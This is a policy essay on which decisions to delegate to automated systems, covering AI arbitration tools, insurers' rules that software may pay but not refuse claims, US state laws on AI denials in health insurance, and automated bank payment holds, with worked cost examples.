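The researchers did not grade whether the right side won. They counted a ruling as well grounded even if better legal authority was available, and one ruling that passed shows how little this requires. A manufacturer claimed $1.2 million after a factory fire, and its insurer refused to pay because the policy excluded poor maintenance. Arbitrus.ai ruled for the insurer. It relied on a precedent about whether a state guarantee scheme had to cover a claim after an insurer became insolvent, which has almost nothing to do with maintenance.

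In the other case, a builder wanted $180,000 that its client had withheld over alleged defects. Arbitrus.ai cited a decision in which an appeal court had found a genuine dispute about the quality of the work and sent the matter back for further proceedings. Arbitrus.ai then treated the same kind of dispute as a reason to rule for the builder.

Both cases depended on contested facts, and the test gave the system no way to establish them. Gandall and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. Each brief contained all the facts and arguments needed for a ruling, and they suggest that future tests include parties who change their positions or present facts deceptively. Respondents won 66 of the 100 cases, including 10 of the 12 insurance disputes. Gandall and colleagues mention structural bias as a possible explanation but think it more likely that respondents had better legal arguments. Nobody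 can tell which explanation is right without an independent view of who should have won.

The test shows that Arbitrus.ai can produce complete rulings with real citations from short, tidy files. To learn whether it decides well, someone could give it real files with the awards removed and have several experienced arbitrators decide the same files separately. If pairs of arbitrators pick the same winner 85% of the time, a system that agrees with a typical arbitrator 85% of the time is doing about as well as could be expected.

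The scenarios ranged from data breaches to mining royalties, so Fortuna seems to do little screening by case type. It relies instead on a human check at the start. The paper argues that this check would have caught the two rulings with poor authority, but under the plan it describes, staff will review only the first several arbitrations for a new client. Parties have a limited right of appeal to a human, which the makers also expect to phase out.

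### The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) started with a much narrower class. Its AI Arbitrator, launched in November 2025, at first took only two-party construction disputes with no live witnesses. *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) explains that starting narrow let the association test the system's accuracy and oversight, and leaves multi-party and cross-border cases for later. *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* answers "Not yet" to the question of whether the tool suits complex or subjective cases.

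The association trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards, according to Mayer Brown (2025), and refined it with examples that experts had labelled. A case goes through these steps:

1. Both parties agree to use the system. If either refuses, the case follows the ordinary procedure.
2. The parties submit their arguments, evidence and legal authority. The AI summarises these, and the parties correct any mistakes.
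3. The AI writes a summary of the whole case with a timeline and a list of key issues. The parties comment on it for the arbitrator.
4. The AI analyses the key issues, and the human arbitrator reviews the analysis and gives feedback.
5. The AI drafts an award, which the arbitrator revises and issues.

The parties' checks are valuable because the parties are best placed to notice factual errors, such as a misread invoice. But they never see the analysis of the key issues or the draft award, so only the arbitrator can catch bad reasoning before the award is issued.

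In April 2026 the law firm Dechert wrote that the association would extend the AI Arbitrator to other types of dispute later in the year, and the AI Arbitrator now takes commercial cases too. The association kept the limits on parties and documents but relaxed the limit on subject matter. This change is significant because a commercial dispute could be about a software licence or a shipment of steel, and construction awards are a less obvious guide to either.

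The American Arbitration Association says its governance work for the extension includes evaluating the system's reliability and possible bias. A committee oversees compliance, ethics and the model's outputs, and arbitrators receive training in reviewing AI analyses. In May 2026 the association also appointed its first vice president for legal AI governance (American Arbitration Association, 2026). These steps are sensible, but an outsider can't learn much about accuracy from them. It would help to know how often arbitrators change the outcome in the draft award, and whether they do so more often in commercial cases than in construction cases.

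The American Arbitration Association reports cost savings of 35–45% and decisions 20–25% faster, and in one place describes these figures as early results from construction disputes. But *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), an article by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reports that the system had not issued any awards as of March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. The article already quotes the same percentages, so they probably began as projections or rest on a handful of cases.

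### Why easy cases still get a human arbitrator

The cases the AAA has picked out may be easy only in some respects, which could explain why an arbitrator is paid to decide them. Limiting a case to documents and two parties simplifies the procedure, but the arbitrator may still have to decide whether a wall was badly built or how much a delay cost.

The amount in dispute also matters. If the arbitrator's part of the work costs $2,000 and the dispute is worth $50,000, human review pays for itself if it prevents a wrong outcome in 4% of cases. In a $100 dispute on eBay, a $40 review would have to prevent a wrong outcome in 40% of cases. Even if the machine were equally good at both types of dispute, it would make sense to keep a person only in the larger one.

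The association's other product suggests that whether an award is binding also matters. The American Arbitration Association's (2026) Resolution Simulator uses the same reasoning as the AI Arbitrator to give one party a simulated decision in a documents-only dispute. The case type and software are the same, but the association lets the AI produce this decision, which binds nobody. Binding awards also raise legal problems. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reports doubts that US courts would enforce an award that no human had signed, and Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that a Canadian decision set an award aside for overreliance on AI.

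The association itself cites trust as the reason for using a human arbitrator. In a video that Quinn Emanuel quotes, it says that nobody would trust an AI arbitrator that answered two seconds after someone pressed a button. If trust is the reason, the human arbitrator is there partly to persuade parties to opt in, and the association might keep one even if the drafts never needed changing.

### Germany's bar on automated discretion

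German law limits full automation by type of case. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act lets public authorities issue a fully automated administrative act, such as a permit or a demand for a fee, only if a legal provision allows it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Discretion means that the authority may choose between several lawful outcomes. A margin of assessment means that it has some freedom to judge whether a legal requirement is met, such as whether a candidate is suitable for a post.

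Under this rule, a computer could charge a fixed fee for late registration if a law allowed it, but if the law says an official "may" waive the fee for hardship, the computer could not make that decision alone. This holds regardless of the size of the fee or the accuracy of the computer. The best argument for such a strict line is that discretion exists so that somebody will consider the individual case, and a low average error rate doesn't show that anybody has considered it.

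Some disputes fall between those settled by fixed rules and those left to a judge's discretion. In personal injury cases, which the senior English judge Sir Geoffrey Vos has discussed as candidates for machine decision, published ranges for compensation narrow the judge's choice without removing it. Legislators can also replace discretion with a fixed schedule. This makes outcomes more predictable, but a schedule can't account for hardship that legislators didn't foresee.

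A ban on automating discretionary decisions would not have stopped Robodebt, because its income averaging involved no discretion. Germany's other condition, that a specific law must authorize the automation, might have helped more. Someone drafting that law might have noticed that averaging had no legal basis.

### A routine case with an unusual fact

Suppose a buyer pays $90 for a camera and reports that it never arrived. The courier's record shows a delivery to the right address, so under the marketplace's rule the seller wins. But the building had been evacuated after a fire, and the buyer had asked the seller the day before to hold the parcel. The seller replied "no problem" and sent it anyway.

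The case looks suitable for a machine by every feature in this section. It has two parties, a fixed rule, a settled question and a delivery record that anyone can check. The software applies the rule correctly but reaches a result that most people would find unfair. A sample check might not reveal the problem, because the outcome matches the rule.

The check that decides whether a machine can handle a dispute depends on the information the system has at the start, and an online form may have no place to report an unusual fact such as a fire. eBay had buyers choose from set options instead of writing their own first message, because angry buyers tended to insult sellers. This kept negotiations calmer but made it harder to raise an unusual fact early. A language model could find a seller's promise in the messages between the two parties, but it would then need permission to depart from the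 rule, or a way to pass the case to someone with that permission. A staff member working from a script might not do any better.

German law also tries to deal with this. When an authority automates a decision, section 24 of the same Act requires it to consider relevant facts the person affected provides that the automated process would miss. Tax returns have a free-text field for such facts, and filling it in is a reason for an official to handle the case.

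A marketplace could copy this, but it would have to pay for the reviews. Suppose it decides 100,000 cases a year, 5% of users write something in the box, and one in five of those entries contains a fact that matters. Reviewing all 5,000 entries at $40 each would cost $200,000 and find 1,000 such cases, or $200 per case found. That is hard to justify for a $90 camera but easy for a $2,000 welfare payment. Even when the case type looks right for a machine, the sum at stake affects how hard the deployer should look for exceptions.

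### Where software developers draw the line

People in other fields also sort tasks by type when they decide what to hand to AI. In July 2026, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues published *You Shall Not Pass!*, a survey of 448 Microsoft developers about where they did and did not want AI in their work over the next few years. The researchers used three language models to place 1,535 answers on a five-level scale, from no AI to full automation, and two people checked a sample.

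In 74% of the answers, the developers wanted to approve the AI's work before it took effect or to give it a smaller role. In 10%, they would let AI act unless a person stopped it, and in 16% they accepted full automation. Compared with writing code, the odds of accepting more autonomy were 67% higher for testing, security and other quality work, 58% lower for design and planning, and 67% lower for a group of tasks that included mentoring, learning and communication.

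Some of the reasons resemble those for sorting disputes. The researchers suggest that developers were more willing to delegate testing because checking is already part of it, and developers described design mistakes as hard to reverse. But developers also gave AI less autonomy in tasks they enjoyed and identified with. One liked the challenge of writing code and so did not want AI to write all of it. That is a good reason to keep a task, but it has nothing to do with whether the AI would make more mistakes.

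The survey measured preferences at a single company that is keen on AI, and developers with strong views may have been more likely to answer. Even these developers differed in how much AI autonomy they accepted. Task type, attitudes and experience together explained only about 7% of the variation, while lasting differences between individuals explained a further 42%. An arbitration body or insurer that asked its staff which cases need a human could therefore end up with quite different rules depending on whom it asked.

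## Favourable and adverse decisions: automatic payment, human refusal

Deployers can also sort decisions by their outcome. In insurance, the most common rule is that the system may pay a claim on its own, but only a person may refuse one. The system assesses every claim first, and staff see only the ones it would not pay.

### Insurers that pay automatically

Allianz pays simple claims on its German pet insurance within a few hours. A human expert takes over if the system is uncertain, and customers can always reach a person. Allianz does not mention sending potential rejections to a human, as it does in Australia, so some of the 49.7% of claims that the German system handled alone in 2025 could have been refusals.

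The American insurer Lemonade has reported in its filings that it automates more than half of its claims. Its 2020 prospectus described a claims bot that could pay or decline some claims without human involvement, but in 2021, after public criticism of how it used customers' videos, the company said that it never lets AI reject a claim. According to Lemonade (2026), claims handling cost a record-low 5% of premiums in the second quarter, and the company now has more than 2.5 times the premiums of four years ago with fewer employees. These figures do not measure how often the system is right.

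Health insurers also seem more willing to automate approvals than refusals. State insurance regulators surveyed 93 insurers for a 2025 report, summarised in the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). The survey asked about *prior authorization*, in which a doctor must get the insurer's agreement before treating a patient. Among companies selling individual major medical cover, 68% used or were exploring AI to approve these requests, and 12% to deny them.

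### Why refusals are more often wrong

The best argument for this gate may be statistical. Suppose 1,000 people claim $300 each and 940 of the claims are valid. The system misjudges 5% of the valid claims and 5% of the invalid ones.

| | Valid claims | Invalid claims | Share of these decisions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| System would pay | 893 | 3 | 0.3% |
| System would refuse | 47 | 57 | 45% |

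At $40 per review, checking all 104 refusals would cost $4,160 and could save honest claimants up to $14,100. Checking all 896 payments would cost $35,840 and save the insurer at most $900. Reviewing only the refusals is worthwhile here even if a dollar matters as much to the insurer as to the claimant.

This result depends on most claims being valid. If half of them were invalid, the same system would be wrong in 5% of its refusals and 5% of its payments, and the statistical argument for treating them differently would disappear. The result also depends on how readily the system refuses. If it refused only in very clear cases, such as a policy that expired a year before the loss, perhaps 1% of its refusals would be wrong. An insurer would then spend $4,000 on reviews for each $300 mistake it found, and could reasonably question whether a person needs to confirm an expiry date.

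### The argument from harm

Supporters of the gate more often argue from the harm each mistake does. They say that a wrongful refusal hurts someone less able to bear it, that the insurer gains by refusing, and that a wrongful payment costs little.

The point about hardship is mostly right when the claimant is an individual. Lemonade has 3.5 million customers, so if they shared the cost of a mistaken $300 payment, each would pay less than a hundredth of a cent. A mistaken refusal costs one household the full $300. In health insurance, the harm can be much greater than the sum claimed, because a patient who can't pay may go without treatment. But a shipping company claiming for damaged cargo may be much richer than the small mutual insurer that covers it.

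Insurers gain from wrongful refusals that nobody challenges, although slow or ungenerous insurers lose customers. US health insurers must spend at least 80% or 85% of premiums on care and quality improvement or refund the difference, which limits what they can gain by refusing claims.

The larger problem with this premise is that staff work for the same insurer. An adjuster whose bonus depends on refusals can be as prone to wrongful refusals as a badly tuned system. The premise therefore supports changing how insurers reward refusals at least as much as it supports human review. Nebraska's *Legislative Bill 77* (2025) does both. It allows only clinicians to make denials, and it bars companies that review treatment requests from taking pay based on the number of denials or rewarding their reviewers for denials.

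The claim that wrongful payments cost little is the weakest of the three. A single wrongful payment does cost little, but an insurer that handles a million claims a year and wrongly pays $300 on 3% of them has to collect another $9 million in premiums, some of it from people who are also poor.

Automatic payment also rewards anyone who learns what the system will accept. In the example above, if dishonest claimants learned to get half of the invalid claims through, wrongful payments would rise from 3 to 30, totalling $9,000. Reviewing every payment would still cost far more, and would be worthwhile only if at least about 13% of payments were wrong. On $3,000 claims, that threshold falls to 1.3%, so an insurer has reason to cap the size of the claims it pays automatically.

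This premise is hardest to defend in medicine. A mistaken approval for back surgery can cost tens of thousands of dollars and put the patient through an operation that doesn't help. Careful review of approvals, as well as refusals, is then in the patient's interest.

Senator Tina Orwall, who sponsored Washington State's law on AI in health insurance, argued instead that only physicians should be able to deny care because they have taken an oath to do no harm (Washington Senate Democrats, *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization transparency signed into law*, 2026). This is an argument about responsibility and doesn't depend on physicians making fewer mistakes than algorithms. But it would apply equally to approving a harmful operation, and Washington lets algorithms approve care.

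### How six states word the rule

Several US states have written versions of this gate into health insurance law, mostly for judgements of *medical necessity*, or whether a patient needs the treatment a doctor has requested.

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. A clinician must decide, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026) explicitly allows algorithms to approve requests but not to deny care without human review. The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) does not mention AI, although earlier versions focused on it, according to the American Medical Association's *State Legislative Activity* (2025). The final text requires the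 insurer's medical director to review each denial and not to rely solely on anyone else's recommendation, a rule that covers a junior colleague's advice as well as a computer's.

Nebraska's law and the Iowa Legislature's *House File 2635* contain a weaker rule that AI may not be the "sole basis" for a denial. The Texas Legislature's wording appears to be the strictest.

| State | Rule on denials for medical necessity | In force |
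|---|---|---|
| California | Software may not deny, delay or modify care; a clinician decides | January 2025 |
| Texas | An automated system may not make the decision "wholly or partly" | Plans issued or renewed from January 2026 |
| Nebraska | AI may not be the sole basis; a physician or clinical peer decides | January 2026 |
| Washington | AI may not be the sole means; a clinician decides | June 2026 |
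| Arizona | The medical director reviews each denial and uses independent judgement | July 2026 |
| Iowa | AI may not be the sole basis | July 2026; a clinician must decide from January 2027 |

Suppose software recommends refusing a patient four more weeks of physiotherapy. An experienced claims employee with no clinical licence reads the records, agrees and refuses. In December 2026, this refusal would satisfy Iowa's clause on AI, because the employee's own reading is a second basis for the decision. It would break the law in California and Washington, where only a clinician may refuse. It would also break Nebraska's law, which has a "sole basis" clause but separately requires a physician or clinical peer. Summaries of these laws can mislead. For example, the Kansas Legislative Research Department describes California's law as a ban on AI as the "sole means" of denial, but the text bars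 software from denying care at all.

Suppose the medical director, a physician with the right expertise, reads the records and then agrees with the software. That denial should be lawful in all the states except perhaps Texas, where it depends on what "partly" means. A patient could argue that the software partly made the decision because the physician found its recommendation persuasive. Texas even defines an automated decision system to include one that only suggests or recommends.

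But the bill's history supports a milder reading. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 815* used the "sole basis" wording when it was first introduced. A committee version of *S.B. No. 815* (2025) instead banned any use of software to suggest, recommend or assist in a denial. Legislators then removed those words, so they probably didn't intend to ban recommendations. The Texas Medical Association, which backed the bill, interprets the final text in its *2025 Legislative Wrap-Up* (2025) as requiring a qualified person to make the determination. The law also exempts fraud detection, which could allow software to block a medical bill as suspicious even when it could not refuse the same bill as unnecessary.

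### Federal opposition and insurers' replies

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that threatened states with lawsuits and the loss of some federal funding over "excessive" AI regulation. The order does not repeal these state laws. Usually only Congress can override state law, and it had twice declined to pass a ban on state AI regulation, according to KFF Health News' *Red and Blue States Alike Want To Limit AI in Insurance*. Carmel Shachar, a health policy scholar at Harvard Law School, told the outlet that a challenge to the order would very likely succeed.

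States have continued to legislate. *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (Becker's, 2026) lists new laws in seven states, and *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) adds Indiana and Maryland. Several of these laws take effect in 2027 or later. None of the state laws applies to self-insured plans, in which an employer pays for its workers' care itself, because only the federal government can regulate those.

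Some insurers say they already do not use AI to refuse claims. Cigna's chief executive, David Cordani, told Congress in early 2026 that AI is "never used for a denial". The company faces a lawsuit over doctors who allegedly denied claims in batches, but says AI does not power that process. If Cordani is right, a ban should change little at Cigna, although insurers and courts may disagree about what counts as using AI.

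Insurers also complain about the number of different rules. The trade group AHIP wants a single national framework. Dan Jones of the Alliance of Community Health Plans, which represents some nonprofit insurers, argues that dealing with a patchwork of laws takes time away from getting patients the right care. The physiotherapy example partly supports this complaint, since the same refusal can be lawful in one state and unlawful in the next. But an insurer could avoid most of the difficulty by having a suitably qualified physician read the records before every denial, and the main objection to that is presumably the cost.

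### The nH Predict lawsuit

Patients suing UnitedHealth, one of the largest US health insurers, allege roughly that a clinician's signature meant little because the insurer had already decided what the clinician should conclude. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth built nH Predict, an algorithm that compares a patient with about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient should need.

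The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man who fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and the family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The complaint, filed in Minnesota in November 2023, alleges that the company overrode doctors' judgements with a model it knew had a 90% error rate. UnitedHealth has said the tool helps plan care and does not make coverage decisions.

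Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, explains that the 90% figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Those patients probably had unusually strong cases, so the figure doesn't show how many of the other denials were wrong.

The court has not decided whether the allegations are true. In February 2025, it allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to go ahead. It also excused the plaintiffs from first completing Medicare's appeals process, because many patients might suffer irreparable harm in the meantime. UnitedHealth has since had to hand over internal information.

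Potter, a critic of the industry, also cites naviHealth documents that set a 2023 target for staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the algorithm's projected days. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. Even if it applied only to the average stay, staff who gave one patient more time would have had to give another less. If the documents are accurate, reserving refusals for people would have left those people little freedom to disagree with the algorithm.

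Lokken had a Medicare Advantage plan, a private alternative to traditional Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and disabled Americans. Since January 2024, federal rules have required these plans to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances and to have a suitable clinician review those decisions. The rules would not stop an insurer from setting a target like naviHealth's, but they might make such a target harder to defend.

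### WISeR

Traditional Medicare began a large test of AI-assisted review in January 2026. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR, requires advance approval for services such as spinal steroid injections and nerve stimulation in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The table above includes laws from three of those states, but they do not govern traditional Medicare.

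Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* that private technology companies use AI to review the requests, and that a human clinician must review every denial. The companies can earn a share of the savings. According to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, their pay depends on "requests that did not result in a paid claim". A company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal.

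WISeR thus keeps a person in charge of refusals and pays that person's employer when no treatment follows. The auditor's wording is broader than "denials". It could include a request that a doctor abandons after weeks of waiting, so a contractor might profit from delay without any clinician refusing the request.

The model has a serious rationale. Traditional Medicare pays for each service, which gives doctors a reason to order more, as Yaver (2026) explains in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* before criticising the model. Early results suggest WISeR reduces use. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises a study by Neprash and Barnett of the first six months. Compared with other states, spinal steroid injections fell by about 15% and other targeted services by about 20%, while services outside the programme did not change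 significantly. The data include patients who are not in Medicare, so the fall among Medicare patients may have been larger.

The study does not show how many of the missing treatments would have helped. Medicare considers these services low-value on average, but some patients benefit from them. Human review of denials can't protect a patient whose doctor decides the request isn't worth the trouble, because there is no denial to review.

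Records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation obtained by suing the government describe a difficult start to Medicare's AI prior authorization experiment. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) reports widespread delays and denials, and accounts of harm to patients. *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare's New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026) reports 5,944 denials and a wait of 83 days. The number of denials is hard to interpret without knowing how many were justified. The complaints about delay are more convincing, because the Medicare agency itself wrote to four of the six contractors between January and March about problems including backlogs, missing paperwork and questionable patterns of denials. Federal officials still defend the approach, saying that prior authorization can help reduce fraud and contain costs (Tahir, 2026, *Medicare's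 AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*).

### Waiting as a temporary refusal

Sending a claim to a person instead of refusing it can still harm the claimant, who has no money or treatment while the claim waits. If the system pays most people within hours and sends the rest to a queue for three weeks, it has in effect refused them for three weeks without any person making that decision.

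Automation can lengthen the queue for human review. Suppose 1,000 claims used to take staff 20 minutes each, or 333 hours in total. The system now pays 896 of them automatically, and the remaining 104 are difficult enough to take an hour each. If the insurer cuts its staff by about 90% to match the fall in cases, it has 33 staff hours for 104 hours of work, and the backlog grows by 71 hours with every thousand claims.

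California's ban on software that "delays" care may not prevent this, because any system that approves some requests and passes others on for review delays the second group a little. Deadlines are more practical. California generally allows five business days for a decision, and Washington allows three calendar days, excluding holidays, for ordinary electronic requests. Both periods start only once the insurer has the information it needs, so asking for another document can extend the wait.

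Nebraska law also treats a request as approved if the reviewer misses the deadline. This penalty suits the problem well because the insurer bears the cost of its own backlog. But it could tempt reviewers to refuse difficult requests on the last day, so regulators would need to watch for a rise in denials just before the deadline. It would also be risky for large property claims, where a fraudster could get a claim approved by overwhelming the staff with paperwork.

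### Partial payment

Many decisions are partly favourable and partly adverse. If a policyholder claims $300 and the system pays $180, the insurer can count this as a payment, even though the policyholder gets $120 less than they claimed. Lokken's rehabilitation was likewise approved, but only for 19 days.

The state laws deal with this unevenly. California bars software from modifying care, and Washington treats approval of a less intensive service as an adverse decision that the patient can challenge. Iowa's law covers a "downgrade", which includes changing an urgent request to a standard one. Texas defines an adverse determination as a finding that care is unnecessary, inappropriate or experimental, which may not cover a decision to pay less for care the patient has already received.

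Insurers can do that by *downcoding*, which means paying for a cheaper service than the one on the doctor's bill. Indiana has barred AI as the sole basis for downcoding since July 2026, Silverboard and colleagues report. From 2028, Illinois will require a person to make or review each downcoding decision, according to Becker's.

In home insurance, it makes sense to let the system apply reductions that follow from arithmetic and have a person approve those that depend on judgement, such as the value of a six-year-old sofa. A policy with a $100 deductible pays $200 on a $300 loss, and that subtraction doesn't need human review. Treating every reduction as adverse would be simpler, but it could send most claims to staff.

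Without a rule like this, the gate gives insurers a reason to prefer low offers. If a refusal costs $40 in staff time and a reduced payment costs nothing to review, a system tuned to minimise total cost will tend to offer $100 on a doubtful $300 claim. Some claimants will accept because they need the money. The insurer's refusal rate will fall, which will look like an improvement even though customers may be worse off.

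### Who faces scrutiny

A system that pays some people automatically also selects which people staff will examine. This can produce unequal results even if the system never refuses anyone and staff treat every file they review alike.

Suppose two groups each submit 500 valid claims. The system automatically pays 95% of claims from the first group but only 80% from the second, perhaps because the second group's receipts are more often handwritten or their vets use an unfamiliar invoice format. Staff review the rest and wrongly refuse 5% of them, which is about one of the 25 claims from the first group and five of the 100 from the second. Members of the second group are therefore four times as likely to wait for a review and to be wrongly refused.

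An audit of the staff would show the same 5% error rate for both groups, and the system issues no refusals to audit. California and Washington forbid insurers to use AI that discriminates directly or indirectly, which could cover this case if the groups differ by something like race or disability. But regulators may not have the data to notice. According to National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026), insurers in Washington must report the percentage of denials that AI aided, and those in Maryland must report whether they used AI in adverse decisions. Neither requirement covers who was approved automatically.

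Insurers can check this themselves by comparing how often the system immediately pays claims from different groups. They can also send staff a random sample of the claims that the system would have paid. If these claims are unlabelled and in the same queue as the others, reviewers can't assume that every file is suspicious. The drawback is that some customers with valid claims will wait longer than necessary.

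## Reversibility: holding payments and freezing accounts

Delaying a payment is easier to defend than refusing it, because the deployer can still pay later. For the same reason, banks let software respond to suspected fraud with a *hold* (a temporary block on a payment, account or benefit), which staff can lift if the customer turns out to be honest. Holds seem easy to reverse, which favors delegating them, but they are still adverse decisions because they delay what the customer asked for, and that is a reason to leave them to staff.

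### What counts as reversible

Reversibility depends on whether the deployer can undo an action, how long that takes, and what harm remains afterwards. Deployers tend to consider only the first. A bank employee can unfreeze an account with a few keystrokes, but a tenant whose account stays frozen for six weeks may lose their flat.

The harm of a wrong hold can be written as

*H* = *dt* + *r*

where *d* is the harm per day, *t* is the number of days and *r* is the harm that lifting the hold cannot repair. Suppose a hold costs a customer $15 a day in borrowing and wasted time, and causes a $35 late fee that nobody refunds. If it lasts four days, the total is $95. If it lasts 30 days, the total is $485. Lifting the hold stops the daily harm from growing, but it doesn't compensate the customer for the harm so far.

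The formula treats every day of a hold alike, which is often wrong. Someone with a little cash may hardly notice the first two days and then miss a rent payment on the third. A deployer that estimates *d* from short holds will therefore probably underestimate the harm of long ones.

### Option value

The main argument for automating holds comes from environmental economics. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of wild land when nobody yet knows how valuable it will be in its natural state. Waiting has an additional value, which economists call *option value*, because development is permanent and a decision to wait can change as people learn more. Claude Henry similarly concluded in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974) that a planner who replaces uncertain outcomes with their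 averages, and ignores the chance to learn, will choose irreversible projects too often.

Suppose a $1,000 payment has a 14% chance of being fraudulent. Releasing it has an expected cost of $140. Refusing it costs the customer $300 if they are honest, for an expected cost of $258. If the bank had only these two choices, it should release the payment. But if a one-day hold costs an honest customer $20 and lets the bank find out whether the payment is fraudulent, the expected cost is about $17, which is $123 less than releasing it.

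For the hold to be worthwhile, the bank must not only be able to lift it but also learn something during the day. Otherwise, it has spent $17 and still has to choose between releasing and refusing the payment. The payment must also be hard to recover once released. Fraudsters usually move stolen money on quickly, and EUbusiness' *Settlement in Seconds, Risk in Real Time* (2026), an industry article, points out that a transfer that arrives in ten seconds on a Sunday can't be recalled on Monday. If the bank could usually recover 90% of the money, releasing the payment would cost an expected $14, which is less than the $17 cost of the hold.

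Payment holds have to be automated because no employee can examine a payment in ten seconds. Without an automated hold, a person would have no time to decide.

### From card declines to closed accounts

Banks have several ways to respond to suspicion, and some are much easier to reverse than others.

| Act | How it usually ends | Harm that may remain | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declined card payment | The customer confirms the payment or uses another card | A missed purchase | Software |
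| Delayed transfer | The bank releases or refuses it within days | Late fees, a missed deadline | Software flags it; practice varies after that |
| Frozen account | The bank finishes its checks, perhaps after weeks | Unpaid rent and bills | Software or staff, depending on the bank and the reason |
| Closed account | The customer finds another bank | A fraud record, trouble opening accounts | Banks seldom disclose this |

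A card terminal waits only a few seconds for an answer, so software has to decide whether to decline the payment. For delayed transfers, software may start the hold and let staff decide how long it lasts.

When a UK bank suspects that an incoming payment is the proceeds of crime, the FCA's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) gives the assessment to a person, either the bank's nominated officer or someone acting for them. The bank may also ask the National Crime Agency for permission to move the money, and the agency has seven working days to reply. If it refuses, the bank must wait up to another 31 days, and a court can extend this. Meanwhile, the law may forbid the bank to tell the customer why the money is unavailable, which makes it harder for an honest customer to supply the information that would end the freeze.

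Closing an account can be hard to reverse, even though the customer can open another one, because a British bank can also record suspected fraud with Cifas, a database that other banks check. The record can last six years. Cifas requires enough evidence for the bank to report the matter to the police with confidence. That is a much higher standard than a suspicious score, which makes sense given how long the effects last.

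### Rules in the UK, the EU and Singapore

UK banks have had a specific power to delay suspicious outgoing payments since 30 October 2024. The power is often called a 72-hour hold, and DLA Piper's *Payment execution time limits* (2024) explains that the 72 hours are added to the ordinary time limit. That limit is the end of the business day after the bank receives the order. *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) set the final limit at the end of the fourth business day after receipt, so a payment ordered on a Friday could wait until the following Thursday.

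To use the power, the bank must establish, by the end of the next business day, reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. It may use the delay only to contact the payer or others who can help it decide. It must tell the payer about the delay, the reasons for it and any information it needs, unless the law prevents this. These conditions closely match the option value argument, because the bank must use the delay to learn something. The minister who announced the power said it would give banks time to "break the fraudster's spell", according to EMM Legal's *The new Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 gives banks more time*.

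The FCA tells banks to consider their fraud detection technology's assessments, but says an unusual payment is only a basis for further enquiry, which may need judgement. The guidance would allow software to pause a payment at once and a person to decide before the next deadline whether there are grounds for a longer delay. Banks must release the payment as soon as they establish that they should. They will probably also need staff whom customers can reach in real time.

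Euro-area banks already have to offer transfers that arrive within ten seconds. The EU is preparing a new Payment Services Regulation that would require real-time monitoring of these transfers, according to Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*. Banks that receive a payment flagged as suspicious would have to freeze it, as RegTech Analyst's *New EU deal strengthens protections for payment users* reports. Software would almost certainly have to place that freeze, because the recipient would otherwise have access to the money within seconds.

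The EU's member governments adopted the text by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026, according to Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026). Parliament's final vote is due on 14 December. Banks would also have 15 business days to refund customers tricked by scammers posing as their bank, with some conditions, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026). Most of the regulation would apply 21 months after it enters into force, probably around the end of 2028.

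Singapore treats short and long holds differently. Its main retail banks reject, or hold for 24 hours, online transfers that would take more than half the money out of an account containing at least S$50,000. A computer can apply that rule. For longer restrictions, the Protection from Scams Act 2025 gives the decision to the police, who can order a bank to restrict the account of someone they reasonably believe is about to pay a scammer. An order lasts up to 30 days. The police can extend it, and they can let the person withdraw money for living expenses while the rest stays out of the scammer's reach.

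### How much a wrong hold can cost

Suppose a bank processes 1,000,000 payments, and 0.1% of them are fraudulent. Its system catches 80% of the frauds and wrongly holds 0.5% of the legitimate payments, so it stops 800 frauds and holds 4,995 legitimate payments. At $1,000 per fraud, it prevents $800,000 in losses, so the holds save money overall only if the average wrong hold costs less than about $160.

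Even with a 0.5% error rate, only about one hold in seven stops a fraud, because legitimate payments are so much more common. For the UK standard of reasonable grounds, the FCA requires an objective factual foundation that goes beyond speculation, and a flag that is wrong about six times out of seven may not provide one on its own.

The $160 figure is an average, so it can hide a badly chosen threshold. Suppose the bank could use a stricter threshold that flags fewer payments.

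| Setting | Frauds stopped | Legitimate payments held | Break-even cost of a wrong hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 600 | 999 | About $600 |
| Loose | 800 | 4,995 | About $160 |
| Change from strict to loose | 200 more | 3,996 more | About $50 |

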